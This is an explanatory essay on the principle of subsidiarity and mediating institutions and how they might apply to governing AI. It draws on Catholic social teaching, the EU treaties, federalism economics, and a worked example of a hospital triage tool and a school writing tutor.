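# Subsidiarity and Mediating Institutions in the Governance of AI

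## What are subsidiarity and mediating institutions, and why are they applied to AI?

Subsidiarity is the principle that authority belongs to the closest body able to use it well. Larger bodies have a duty to support that body and should step in only where it cannot cope. Calvinists contributed much to the principle's early history, but it took its standard form in Catholic social teaching, and it entered European Union law in the 1990s. Writers on subsidiarity usually also discuss mediating institutions, the bodies between the individual and the state or large firm, such as professions, unions, churches, schools, neighbourhoods and voluntary associations. If a decision should not be made at the top, one of these institutions would often have to make it.

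Suppose a hospital wants an AI triage tool for its emergency department that reads each new patient's vital signs and nurse's notes and proposes who should see a doctor first. Several bodies could have a say in whether the hospital may use it. The developer, the company that built the tool, has already settled much of how it behaves and could refuse to sell it for this purpose. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the tool to use, and it knows its patients and how few doctors it has on a Saturday night. The medical profession, through its colleges and licensing boards, can rule on when a doctor may rely on the ranking and who is responsible if it ranks a patient too low. The state can demand evidence of safety before the tool is sold. An international body could write one testing standard, so that the developer does not face a different one in every country.

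These bodies are suited to different decisions, so the question of who should govern AI triage has no good answer until someone splits it into parts. Whether the tool misses heart attacks in women is an empirical question, and one large trial will give better evidence than two hundred hospitals with a handful of cases each. How cautious to make the alarm when three doctors are on shift depends on the hospital. Whether a nurse may overrule the ranking without explaining why to a manager is a matter of professional standing.

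### The principle in *Quadragesimo Anno*

The classic statement of subsidiarity comes from Pius XI (1931), in *Quadragesimo Anno*, an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Pius XI began, in paragraph 78, by arguing that individualism had destroyed the associations that once filled social life, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State", and that the state was now overwhelmed by the work those associations used to do.

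Pius XI set out the principle of subsidiarity in paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno*. He wrote that the community does a grave wrong if it takes over what individuals can manage for themselves, and that it is likewise unjust to give a larger body "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". His reason was that social activity should "furnish help" to the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them".

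Subsidiarity is more demanding than "decide things locally", because it depends on whether the lower body *can* do the job. Pius XI opened the same paragraph by conceding that, as conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones once did. Anyone who wants each hospital to evaluate AI models for itself therefore has to show that hospitals are able to. The duty to help is equally part of the text. *Subsidiarity & its Enemies* (Endo, 2001) traces the word to the Latin *subsidium*, which first meant troops held in reserve and later assistance in general. Reserves stay back while the front line holds and come when it breaks. Endo accordingly separates negative subsidiarity, the limits on what a larger body may do to a smaller one, from positive subsidiarity, the larger body's right or even obligation to intervene. In the triage case, negative subsidiarity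 would stop a health ministry from dictating the alarm setting in every emergency department, while positive subsidiarity would have it pay for the trial, publish the error rates and lend small hospitals somebody who can interpret them.

In paragraph 80, Pius XI argued that a state which leaves lesser matters to subordinate groups will do its own work of "directing, watching, urging, restraining" more powerfully. He also wanted public policy to re-establish the "Industries and Professions" as organised bodies. This proposal has an awkward history, because Austria's authoritarian government claimed that the encyclical justified its corporate constitution of 1934. Associations that a government sets up can easily end up working for it.

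Chaplin objects to the usual summary of subsidiarity as "the lowest level possible". He argues in *Subsidiarity and Social Pluralism* that the doctrine presupposes many kinds of community, each with its own claim to govern itself, and he uses Russell Hittinger's word "absorption" for what it forbids. For example, if a ministry passed the triage decision down to its own regional offices, it would decentralise the decision without giving the doctors any more say.

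### Older sources, and Maastricht

Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist jurist and chief legal officer of the port of Emden, spent much of his career defending the city's autonomy against a Lutheran provincial lord and a Catholic emperor. His *Politica* (1603) describes society as a series of associations, which American Reformer's *From Consociatio to Subsidiarity* lists from the family and guild through the city and province to the commonwealth. Smaller associations form each larger one by covenant, handing limited powers upward and keeping the rest. Althusius opposed the French theorist Jean Bodin, who held that sovereignty was absolute and indivisible. Althusius used the word *subsidia*, but Endo notes that he meant the necessities of life that people supply to one another, and that the systematic principle of subsidiarity came later.

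An even earlier formula comes from a church synod held at Emden in 1571. According to Endo, its rule was that a higher synod should take up only what the lower assemblies could not settle, or what concerned all the parishes of the province. The second condition covers what economists now call spillovers, the effects of one body's decision on people who had no part in it. It means that a parish should not decide such matters alone, even if it is able to.

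Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, gave a different reason for caring about small bodies. In *Democracy in America*, he argued that citizens of a democracy are equal and individually weak, so they must learn to act together, which they do by running associations. If government does this for them, they lose the skill and come to need government for more. On this view, citizens lose something even when the central authority does the job well. This argument goes further than Pius XI's test of ability, and it is harder to weigh against the benefits of a central AI system that performs better than the committee it replaces.

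In an 1880 speech at the opening of the Free University of Amsterdam, Abraham Kuyper, a Dutch theologian who later became prime minister, set out "sphere sovereignty", the idea that family, church, science, art and commerce each hold their own authority directly from God rather than from the state. The state polices the borders between the spheres and protects the weak inside each one. Kuyper's spheres sit side by side, whereas the Catholic view places institutions in a graduated order. A follower of Kuyper would therefore care less about which body is smallest than about which sphere a question belongs to. On this view, software engineers who set a clinical standard are intruding on medicine, whatever the size of their firm.

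The word "subsidiarity" reached a wide public through the Maastricht Treaty, which European governments agreed in December 1991. Its preamble calls for decisions "as closely as possible to the citizen", and one article allows the Community to act, outside its exclusive powers, only where the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves. According to Endo, the reasons for adopting the principle were political. In 1988 the German *Länder*, the federal states, had complained to Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, that they were losing control of legislation to Brussels, and Delors needed to calm fears of centralisation while integration went ahead. Soon nearly every party, including Margaret Thatcher for a while, was using the word in its own favour. Endo takes this as a sign of strength, since each level that appeals to subsidiarity accepts that no level is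 absolute. But the word's appeal to both Delors and Thatcher could also suggest that it did not yet settle many disagreements. The article covered only the Community and its member states, so the test left out guilds, professions and churches, the bodies Althusius and Pius XI had most in mind.

### Berger and Neuhaus on mediating structures

In 1977 the sociologist Peter Berger and the Lutheran pastor Richard John Neuhaus revived the idea of mediating institutions in the United States with *To Empower People*, a pamphlet of fewer than fifty pages for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The historian Wilfred McClay, in *Mediating Institutions*, his First Things review of a later edition, gives their definition as the structures that come between a person's private life and "the large institutions of public life". They discussed neighbourhood, family, church and voluntary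 association. McClay notes that they deliberately left out schools because most parents cannot choose the school their child attends. So they considered whether people had any say in an institution as well as how small it was.

Berger and Neuhaus argued that government should at minimum "cease and desist from damaging mediating structures" and that, wherever possible, "public policy should utilize mediating structures for the realization of social purposes". As Philanthropy Daily points out, they accepted in the pamphlet's opening pages that the welfare state was here to stay and wrote that it ought to expand its benefits, through different channels.

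Both demands have proved harder to meet than they sound. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, invoked the first in 2012 against the rule that employers' health plans must cover contraception. The rule did constrain religious charities, but lifting it would have left their employees without that cover, so protecting an institution can harm its own members. Meeting the second demand involves government money, which comes with conditions. Rasmussen, in *Making Others Conditions Our Own*, describes the minimalists' fear of the taxes and regulations that would follow federal dollars. Dan Coats, a Republican senator, tried to avoid this in 1995 with a tax credit that would have let people send $500 of their tax bill to a private anti-poverty charity. He granted that civil society does not revive just because government retreats. Critics go much further. According to Comment, a magazine of Christian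 social thought, one response to Berger and Neuhaus is that they never took account of how much political intervention their programme would need.

Writers also disagree about which bodies count as mediating institutions. Berger and Neuhaus classed big labour and the organised professions as "megastructures", alongside the state and the large corporations. Pius XI had counted professions as mediating bodies, and most people who now apply the idea to AI follow him. Both views have some merit. A national medical association can look like one more bureaucracy to a patient, but it may be the only body large enough to support a doctor who rejects an AI system's ranking when her employer and software supplier both want her to accept it.

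Associations can make rules as well as deliver services. When a medical college writes rules for its members and expels those who break them, that is self-regulation. Under co-regulation, a private body writes or checks the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. In the United States, for example, the Joint Commission, a private organisation, inspects hospitals, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions.

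### Why the idea has come to AI

Many AI products run on a few general-purpose models. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable ones, called frontier models. The triage tool may come from a small firm that rents a frontier model from a much larger developer. If that developer changes the model, patients may be ranked in a different order at every hospital that uses the tool, even though nobody at those hospitals chose the change. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, would give the hospital more control. The hospital could keep on its own machines a copy that the developer could not change or withdraw, but the developer also could not repair a dangerous flaw in that copy.

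The fullest application of subsidiarity to AI is Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, which the Holy See Press Office noted was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Paragraphs 68 to 73, just before the chapter on AI, are devoted to subsidiarity.

When Pius XI warned against absorption in 1931, he had the state in mind. Leo XIV's main departure is to identify technology companies as the highest level, which set terms that families, schools and sometimes governments have to live with. Front Porch Republic's *Subsidiarity* (2026), an essay on education, attributes the companies' position to what they and their owners have accumulated, including data, data centres and computing power.

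One objection to applying subsidiarity to AI companies is that a company is a supplier, and a hospital does not belong to it as a city belongs to a province. The hospital signed a contract and can sign a different one next year. Pius XI also treated corporate power separately from subsidiarity, denouncing an economic dictatorship in the hands of a few in a later discussion of competition and monopoly in *Quadragesimo Anno*. The strength of the objection probably depends on how easily the hospital can switch. If several models would do the job and switching is easy, "higher body" is a metaphor and competition law may be the better remedy. But the developer's choices work much like rules when a hospital has rebuilt its records and training around that developer's system and the two rivals have similar terms.

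Leo XIV also denies that subsidiarity excuses the state from acting. This follows from the duty to help, but it matters more when the body most likely to absorb the others is a company. The state can then protect those other bodies instead of threatening them. A legislature, for example, can make a developer disclose how it tested a model, which no single hospital can do. The risk, as Pius XI feared, is that a state with enough power to discipline the largest firms will keep some of that power for itself.

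His remaining condition is solidarity, which in Catholic teaching means each person's commitment to the good of all. He warns that without it, subsidiarity ends up protecting particular interests. Suppose the triage tool shortens the wait for the sickest patients, and a doctors' association blocks it because it threatens the members' pay. The association is close to the problem and competent to judge it, so the rule about levels alone would not show that its decision is wrong.

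People who apply the encyclical have mostly started with settings closer to everyday life than hospitals. The Front Porch Republic essay treats intellectual formation, or learning to read and think with others, as work that always belongs to persons and local communities, and concludes that technology companies should not be in charge of any of it. That is a strong reason for a school to choose its own tools, but it helps less with the chatbot a pupil opens at home. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, would build subsidiarity into the product, for instance with controls that let a parent stop a chatbot from doing a child's homework, or by training models on public-domain and Creative Commons material instead of data that companies gather by monitoring their users. These measures would give the people affected more control, although the company would still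 design the parental controls and could remove them in a later version.

Political science can lead to similar conclusions without papal teaching. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for American metropolitan areas, where dozens of small governments overlapped and reformers wanted to merge them. Polycentric governance means that many centres of decision, partly independent of one another, govern one problem and adjust to each other. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' assumption that larger units work better by comparing police forces. Smaller forces generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories benefited from scale. The right size therefore depended on the task, a conclusion close to Pius XI's test of ability but reached without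 any theory of natural order. Unlike subsidiarity, polycentric theory puts no duty on the larger body to help the smaller one, and it tolerates overlap that a hierarchy would remove. In a polycentric system the hospital, the medical college and the regulator might all test the triage tool, and one could catch what another missed, but each might also assume that another had tested it.

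## How does the principle settle who should decide?

Suppose the developer of the triage tool releases a new version that ranks patients a little better on average but does worse with patients who speak little English. Someone has to decide whether the hospital switches. Using subsidiarity to settle who that should be takes roughly six steps: name the decision, list the bodies that could make it, presume in favour of the closest, check that it can decide well, check whether its choice harms outsiders, and make any higher body that still wants the decision prove its case.

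The answer depends largely on how the decision is described. Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, distinguishes issues, which are single questions such as whether to grant a particular licence, from subjects, which are whole fields such as healthcare. "Should this hospital install this update in March?" is an issue that the hospital is naturally placed to answer, while "the safety of medical AI" is a subject that seems to belong to a ministry. Both describe the same event, so whoever chooses the description influences who gets to decide. It is sensible to divide the decision into parts first, as with the original tool.

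Listing the candidate bodies can go wrong too. In South Africa, defenders of apartheid long appealed to Kuyper's tradition of sphere sovereignty to justify the "homelands". Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in the EU and Canada*, point out that the regime created these units itself and segregated Black South Africans against their will, rather than sharing power among existing communities. So anyone who lists candidates should ask how each body came to exist and whether its members chose it. Muñiz Fraticelli also argues that subsidiarity works only inside a political order that has already agreed on a final umpire. This seriously limits its use for AI, since a hospital in Nairobi and a developer in San Francisco have no umpire in common.

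The principle presumes that the closest body should decide, but this presumption can be rebutted. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, describes it as a burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. The presumption matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody can show that a ministry would time the update better than the hospital, the hospital keeps the decision without having to prove that it would do better.

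"Unable" needs a definition, because a body may be able to act but unwilling. Canada's Supreme Court asks in some cases whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem, and Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli ask what the federal government should do about a province that could act but won't. Our hospital might have plenty of non-English-speaking patients on whom to check the update but not want to pay for the check. The ministry would then have no ground to step in on a strict reading of "unable", but it would have one if the test were whether patients end up with the protection.

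Spillovers are the other ground for letting a higher body decide. An essay in The Governance Post proposes a sliding scale, which always presumes that decisions should be local but lowers the bar for moving them up where effects cross borders directly, as in security or environmental regulation. The hospital's update mostly affects its own patients, but if the hospital doesn't report an error it finds, patients can suffer at every other hospital that uses the tool.

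On this reasoning, the hospital would choose when to switch, a national body would run a large trial and publish the results by language group, and every hospital would have to report errors. But someone still has to judge whether the higher body has met its burden of proof, and if the ministry judges its own claim, that burden will be easy to meet.

### Governments and associations

Which kind of subsidiarity applies to the hospital in this example depends on whether it is a public body under a ministry or a private charity. Vertical subsidiarity concerns levels of government, such as town, province, nation and European Union. Horizontal subsidiarity concerns the line between the state and associations such as unions, churches and professional bodies. The Maastricht Treaty adopted only the vertical kind.

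Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, thinks the word "subsidiarity" is better used for the horizontal kind. Arguments about democracy or efficiency can settle how much power a province should have, but a church or a union claims an authority over its members that does not come from the state. He proposes a series of questions for judging when the state may interfere. The first is whether the group has a valid claim, meaning that its members need it to hold some authority if it is to protect their interests. The second is how far the claim reaches, and the third is whether the group is doing what it exists to do. If it is, there is a strong presumption against interference, but if it is failing, another body that would do better may step in. The last question is whether some outside consideration overrides the claim.

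Suppose a church forbids its ministers to use AI chatbots when they counsel parishioners, but the government wants them to use chatbots to shorten waiting lists for mental-health care. The church has a strong claim to decide how its ministers work, though not whether parishioners use chatbots at home. If the ministers are serving the people who come to them, the government should leave the rule alone, even if chatbots would let them see more people. But the state would have a reason to intervene if a minister failed to refer a suicidal parishioner to a doctor, regardless of the church's rule on chatbots.

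Barber, in *The Limits of Subsidiarity*, draws the opposite conclusion and would confine subsidiarity to public powers. Private groups succeed partly because their members attend to one another and ignore everybody else. Barber calls this moral myopia and thinks it is defensible only because a state looks after the people these groups leave out. Parents, for instance, may decide how to educate a child, but not whether to. His target is mainly the strong view of the legal philosopher John Finnis, who holds that the state should never take over the formation or management of associations like the family. Da Silva's version is milder, since outside considerations can still defeat a group's claim, and much of the remaining disagreement with Barber is over who must make their case first. Barber's warning seems more useful when a doctors' association blocks a good triage tool to protect its members'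 pay.

### Five theories and one refusal

Even people who apply subsidiarity only to governments disagree about what it is for. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli compare five theories, and the differences are clearest in a single case. Suppose nine of a country's ten provinces report every error by an AI triage tool to a national register. The tenth refuses because it does not want its patients' records to leave the province, though its hospitals learn from the register. May the national government compel it to report?

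Under the theory that comes from Althusius, the government may not take data from the province without the province's consent. The smaller communities formed the larger one by agreement, so the larger one may do only what each of them regards as an improvement on its present position. The government can offer the province something in return for the data, but it must accept a refusal.

The confederalists in the debates over the American constitution feared central tyranny above all, so they too would protect the province. They had more than one way to do so. A veto for the province would leave the register incomplete, but if the constitution required a very large majority, nine provinces might be enough to bind the tenth.

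Economists who write about federalism would readily compel the tenth province to take part. A register that everybody can read is a public good, because it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting and one hospital's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The tenth province is a free rider, and under this theory free riders have no veto. The same theory can also justify leaving a decision to courts, markets or individual hospitals instead of provinces, if that is more efficient.

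In the Catholic theory, the government has the right and the duty to step in when the public good is under threat or a particular group is suffering, and it can judge for itself whether that condition holds. So if the missing data puts patients in danger, the province has to hand it over. But a Catholic thinker would ask why a province was deciding this at all, when hospitals and doctors' colleges may have the better claim.

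The last theory is the liberal one that the two writers associate with philosophers such as John Rawls. It starts from people's interest in controlling the institutions that shape their lives, which is strongest where they share circumstances that others do not, as in the writers' example of Francophones in Quebec. If the tenth province is home to a minority whose medical records an earlier government misused, its refusal deserves far more respect than one based only on the health minister's dislike of paperwork. Whether the province should have a veto, a vote or only a hearing depends on the likely effects of each.

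Follesdal ranks theories of subsidiarity by how far they shield the local unit and how far they promote people's interests. In his 2025 book he finds those that promote people's interests easier to justify, because a theory that mainly shields the unit puts no check on how the unit treats its own people. On his view, the tenth province would have to explain what its patients gain from the refusal. He admits that the theories he prefers give weaker support to local units.

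### The European test and the yellow card

The EU has written one version of subsidiarity into law. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union applies where the Union shares a power with its member states, and it contains two tests. The Union may act only if the aim "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States", whether nationally, regionally or locally, and if the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Granat notes in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance* that the Lisbon Treaty added the mention of regions and localities.

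Both tests take the aim as given. The legal scholar Gareth Davies complained that subsidiarity in the EU "assumes the Community goals" and addresses only who should carry them out. For example, the recitals of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which give the reasons for the law, state that member states cannot sufficiently achieve its objectives, one of which is a single market that works well for AI products. Twenty-seven governments acting separately cannot create a single market, so this aim almost automatically satisfies the test of national insufficiency. If the aim had been only to protect patients from bad triage software, a large member state could have argued that it was able to do this alone.

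Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli observe that a common rule can also leave people worse off than no common rule, if states that want strict protection have to settle for a level the others will accept. Read literally, Article 5(3) barely addresses whether the Union's action is likely to succeed.

National parliaments check whether a draft law meets the tests before it passes. They have eight weeks from receiving the draft to object that it breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, and if objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for drafts on policing and criminal justice, the proposer must review the draft. After this "yellow card", the European Commission may still keep its proposal if it gives reasons.

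Between 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, and 2024, national parliaments used the yellow card three times. In 2012 the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike, while denying that it breached subsidiarity. In 2013 it kept its plan for a European Public Prosecutor's Office, which a smaller group of states later set up among themselves. In 2016 it kept a proposal on the pay of workers posted abroad, arguing that posting crosses borders by its nature, and the proposal became law. The small number of cards could mean that few proposals deserve one, but eight weeks is also a short time for a dozen parliaments to read a draft and coordinate. In the three decades after Maastricht, the EU's Court of Justice annulled no law for breach of subsidiarity.

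German politicians tolerated such a test more easily before a court enforced it strictly. The constitution at first let the federation legislate in shared fields if uniform living conditions called for it, a condition almost any bill could meet. In 1994 an amendment required the federation to show that its law was necessary. According to Granat, the Federal Constitutional Court then found several federal laws incompatible with the requirement, including one on junior professors, and in 2006 a further amendment limited the test to a list of subjects.

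Neither German nor EU law automatically returns a power to a lower level. The German federation may return a matter to the states when the need for a federal law has passed, but it does not have to, and the EU treaty has no provision on the point. This is a defect for AI, because a hospital that cannot evaluate a model this year may well be able to do so with next year's tools, and by then the decision could have moved elsewhere permanently.

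### When does a common rule beat separate ones?

The most exact answer comes from economics. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates set out what he called the decentralization theorem. It applies when a public service benefits only the people of the place that provides it and a central government could not provide it more cheaply. Letting each place choose its own best level is then at least as good as imposing one level on all of them, and better if residents of different places want different levels. A uniform level cannot suit all of these places, and without spillovers or savings from scale, nothing makes up for the misfit.

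Many disputes about AI involve spillovers, so who should decide depends on how large the spillovers are. Suppose two communities each set a rule for voice-cloning software, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. The lenient community wants 2 and the strict one wants 6. Each loses the square of the distance between its rule and the one it wants. Scammers in each community also use the software to telephone people in the other, so each community loses a further *k* times (10 minus the other's strictness), where *k* measures how much harm crosses the border.

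If the communities choose separately, each picks exactly what it wants, because the harm it suffers from outside depends only on its neighbour's rule. The total loss is *k*(10 − 6) + *k*(10 − 2), which is 12*k*. With a single rule *s* for both, the total is (*s* − 2)² + (*s* − 6)² + 2*k*(10 − *s*). This is smallest when *s* = 4 + *k*/2, where it equals 8 + 12*k* − *k*²/2. The 8 is the loss from making two different places share a rule, and *k*²/2 is the gain from counting the harm to neighbours. The single rule therefore gives a smaller total loss only when *k* is greater than 4, so smaller spillovers do harm without justifying a uniform rule. When *k* is 4, each step of leniency next door hurts a community as much as having its own rule two steps away from the one it wants.

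Here are the losses when *k* is 2.

| Arrangement | Lenient community's rule | Strict community's rule | Lenient community's loss | Strict community's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Best single rule | 5 | 5 | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Common minimum of 3, free to go higher | 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Negotiated pair of rules | 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

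The common minimum does better than either local choice or the single rule, because it tightens the laxer rule and leaves the stricter one alone. (The American dispute over whether a federal AI standard should be a minimum or also a maximum is partly about this.) But the lenient community would do worse under it, 9 against 8, and on the Althusian theory it could refuse. The strict community would much prefer the single rule, which is the worst arrangement for the two together.

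They could do better by bargaining. If the lenient community raises its rule to 3 on condition that the strict one raises its rule to 7, each gives up 1 on its own rule and gains 2 from its neighbour's, so both have reason to agree. Each would then gain 1 by quietly going back to its old rule, so somebody has to enforce the bargain. A higher body could do this, which is a much smaller task than writing the rule.

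The model assumes that nobody in the lenient community wants the strict rule. It also treats people's preferences as fixed and their starting points as fair, and Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli criticise economic federalism on both counts. It places no value on self-government and ignores the cost to developers of complying with two rules. It leaves out learning, although having two different rules side by side would show which one worked. It also assumes that harm rises linearly with leniency, which is reasonable for telephone scams but not for an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon, where a single place with lax rules might be enough to endanger everyone.

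The communities would also have to agree on *k* itself. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli imagine a province that attracts firms with low taxes and weak protection for workers. Its neighbours complain of a race to the bottom and call that a spillover. The province does not accept redistribution as an aim, so it sees no harm to count.

### Does the presumption do any work?

The American political theorist Trevor Latimer thinks the presumption for the local has no justification. His article *Against Subsidiarity* (2018) concludes, according to Da Silva, that arguments from efficiency, democracy and liberty all fail to establish one. In the example of the two communities, separate rules are more efficient when *k* is small and a single rule is more efficient when it is large, so efficiency gives no reason to favour the local in advance. The argument from liberty is no stronger, since James Madison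 argued in 1787 that a majority can oppress people more easily in a small place, where there are fewer rival parties. Latimer later extended his criticism to localism. In *Small Isn't Beautiful?* (2024), a Front Porch Republic interview about his book of almost the same name, he defines localism as the claim that we should prioritise the local when we make decisions. He calls its drawbacks "endemic" in a passage quoted by America Magazine.

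Da Silva also argues that subsidiarity is redundant. If democracy or local knowledge is the reason for giving a city some power, one can give that reason directly. Calling it subsidiarity adds nothing and may make a weak claim look respectable. He is also unsure that a presumption exists at all if almost every challenge to it succeeds.

Subsidiarity leaves a decision with the local body unless a higher body can justify taking it over. This default matters when the reasons on each side are uncertain, as they often are with AI. One reason for it is that a town that handles a decision badly can pass it to a higher body later, whereas powers that have moved up tend to stay there. This holds even if local bodies are no better on average. The argument fails where a local mistake would be irreversible, so it is much stronger for a school's homework software than for the release of a dangerous open-weight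 model.

Subsidiarity can also centralise authority. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, trace this to the condition of competence. The presumption in favour of local bodies plausibly protects only those that can show they are able to deal with the problem, and if few can, most authority will move to higher levels. Canada's Supreme Court relied on a test of provincial inability in a 1988 case about dumping at sea. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli recount that the test has served to justify more federal power, partly because it can apply to matters that were never federal, though one might expect it to protect the provinces.

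The condition of competence works badly for AI, because few hospitals, towns or school boards employ anyone who can evaluate a model. If they must prove their ability first, most will fail, and the decision may bypass the ministry and go to the developer, who knows the system best. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the same logic to a hypothetical AI system that is more capable than any human institution at every task. If ability were the only test, subsidiarity would support giving that system the problems that human institutions cannot manage, and there would be constant pressure to widen its remit. The value of self-government is the reason to resist that pressure.

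The answer depends heavily on when someone assesses the lower body's ability. A hospital that would probably fail without help may pass once a ministry has helped it. The duty to help in *Quadragesimo Anno* suggests that help should come before the assessment, but Article 5(3) contains no such step, and a higher body that is short of money has a strong incentive to skip it.

The legal scholar Maria Cahill objects to sorting bodies into higher and lower, which most users of the principle take for granted. In *Theorizing Subsidiarity* (Cahill, 2017) she argues that subsidiarity depends on a prior account of what kinds of groups there are. On Da Silva's reading, she regards the ranking as dogma, detached from the reasons for valuing closeness, and thinks those reasons would support some authority for unions, churches and even boxing clubs. Closeness is hard to judge when software is involved.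 If a fifteen-year-old talks to a chatbot at midnight, her parents are in the next room and her school will see her in the morning, but the company has the record of the conversation. If closeness means having information, the company is the closest body to her. Hardly anyone would conclude that it should have the first claim to decide what is good for her, so closeness must mean something else, probably responsibility for her and knowledge of her over years.

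Colin Rowe would drop closeness as a criterion altogether. As Da Silva and Weinstock summarise his alternative, a people within a democracy has a valid claim to a power if it needs authority over the subject to meet particular needs and has "a collective, active, conceptualization" of the subject, which is roughly a shared working idea of what it involves. These conditions might favour deaf people over any local government in decisions about AI avatars that turn speech into sign language. Deaf people live all over a country, so no town or province is especially close to the matter, but they need the signing to be intelligible, and many of them share firm views about what good signing is. Because the conditions favour groups that have already organised, they work less well for the patients whom a triage tool ranks. Those patients need the tool to work more than anyone does, but most of them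 have never met, and they have no collective idea of it.

In a paper subtitled "Two Cheers Are Quite Enough", which Da Silva and Weinstock also summarise, Follesdal agrees with critics that subsidiarity has serious weaknesses as a way of allocating authority. He defends it as a guide to how bodies use the authority they already have and how courts review them. He and Muñiz Fraticelli argued earlier that the principle can be useful without settling a dispute, provided it makes people argue in public about which bodies count, what the common aim is and what each body's action would probably do. They conceded that other rules could prompt the same debate.

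The yellow card is the closest thing to a test of this idea, and the results are mixed. Each time, the Commission had to give reasons in response to the parliaments' objections, and twice it went ahead anyway. Da Silva worries that arguing in terms of subsidiarity can also hide the interests at stake. In the dispute over the error register, Follesdal's approach would require the tenth province to explain how its refusal benefits its patients, and the national government to explain why data from nine provinces is not enough. The two governments would still have to decide how much privacy is worth giving up for a safer tool.

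## Which choices about an AI system can be made outside the company that built it?

A school board may convince others that it should make a decision about an AI system and still be unable to carry it out, because doing so would require changing a model that another organisation trained. How much the board can do depends on what the choice requires, which can range from a staff meeting to thousands of specialised chips.

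### From training data to appeal

The developer chooses the text, images and code that a model learns from, and the behaviour that training rewards. Outsiders cannot redo this for a frontier model because only a few companies can pay for the computing, so most start from a model whose training data someone else chose. A legislature can still forbid some kinds of data, and a small organisation can train a small model. According to *AI as commons*, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, did this for the Māori language.

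Safety testing is more open, since anyone who can use a model can question it and score the answers. Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access. Allison Stanger's 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes an American executive order of June 2026 under which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to some of their most capable models. After release, a university or charity can publish any failure it finds, but only the developer can fix a closed model.

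The developer also decides whether to release a model, to whom, and whether to publish its weights, the trained parameters. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to some 50 vetted partners instead of the public. Stanger thinks this may well have been responsible, but objects that a single firm made the decision without public deliberation. The developer controls the security of a closed model too, which matters because nobody can recall weights once the developer or a thief has published them.

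OpenAI lets customers change much of how its models behave, but the company sets the limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides built-in behaviour, including what a model refuses to do, into hard rules and defaults. Hard rules bind everybody. They mostly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm and with breaking the law, and they include extra safeguards for users under 18. Deployers and users can change the defaults. Tone can shift with the context, while the default of objectivity gives way only to an explicit instruction. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), states the aim of letting people customise the tool as far as is safe and feasible. Any employee can propose a change to it, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

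Within those limits, the deployer writes standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and adjusts settings such as how much the wording varies between answers. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. It cannot lift a hard rule or be sure that the model will follow its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rulebook, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because no training covers every situation. Models are unlikely to follow a school's instructions more reliably than the developer's.

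Further training on local data, usually called fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters themselves. Anyone with the skill can fine-tune an open-weight model. A closed model can be fine-tuned only if its developer offers this as a service, and the resulting model stays on the developer's machines. A few thousand marked essays may teach a model a school's style of feedback, but they will not make up for a language that was nearly absent from the original training. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals that the developer built in for good reason.

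An organization does not need engineers to decide whether to buy an AI system, how its staff may use it, or how to handle appeals. A school can decline to buy a marking tool, forbid teachers to use it for final grades, and overturn a mark after hearing a pupil's appeal. But it usually cannot find out why the model produced that mark, or make sure that the next pupil who writes in the same way gets a fairer one.

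*The concentration of power in AI labs*, a blog post, quotes an essay arguing that the vast majority of governance questions concern deployment, where professional and academic bodies have the advantage. The essay adds that no number of such bodies can undo the control that a handful of companies have over the most powerful models. Both points fit this chain of decisions, but counting the decisions overstates outsiders' influence, because the early ones limit all the later ones.

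### One school network, two ways to get a model

Suppose a school network with 10,000 pupils wants an AI writing tutor that comments on drafts but never writes them. It could rent a closed model through the developer's interface, in which case the network's software would send each draft to the developer's servers and receive a reply. Or it could download an open-weight model and run it on machines it owns or hires.

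| | Rents a closed model | Runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The developer's published policies, the model's answers, its own records of use | The same, plus the parameters, though rarely the training data |
| Alter | Instructions, settings and filters; the parameters only if the developer sells fine-tuning | All of these, including the refusals |
| Freeze | A dated version, until the developer retires it | Its own copy, for as long as it likes |
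| Refuse | The contract, or an update while the old version is still on sale | Any update, though the licence still binds it |
| Skill | Staff to write instructions, test answers and manage a contract | The same staff, plus engineers to run and secure the servers |
| Money | A charge that rises and falls with use | Machines big enough for the busiest hour, and salaries all year |

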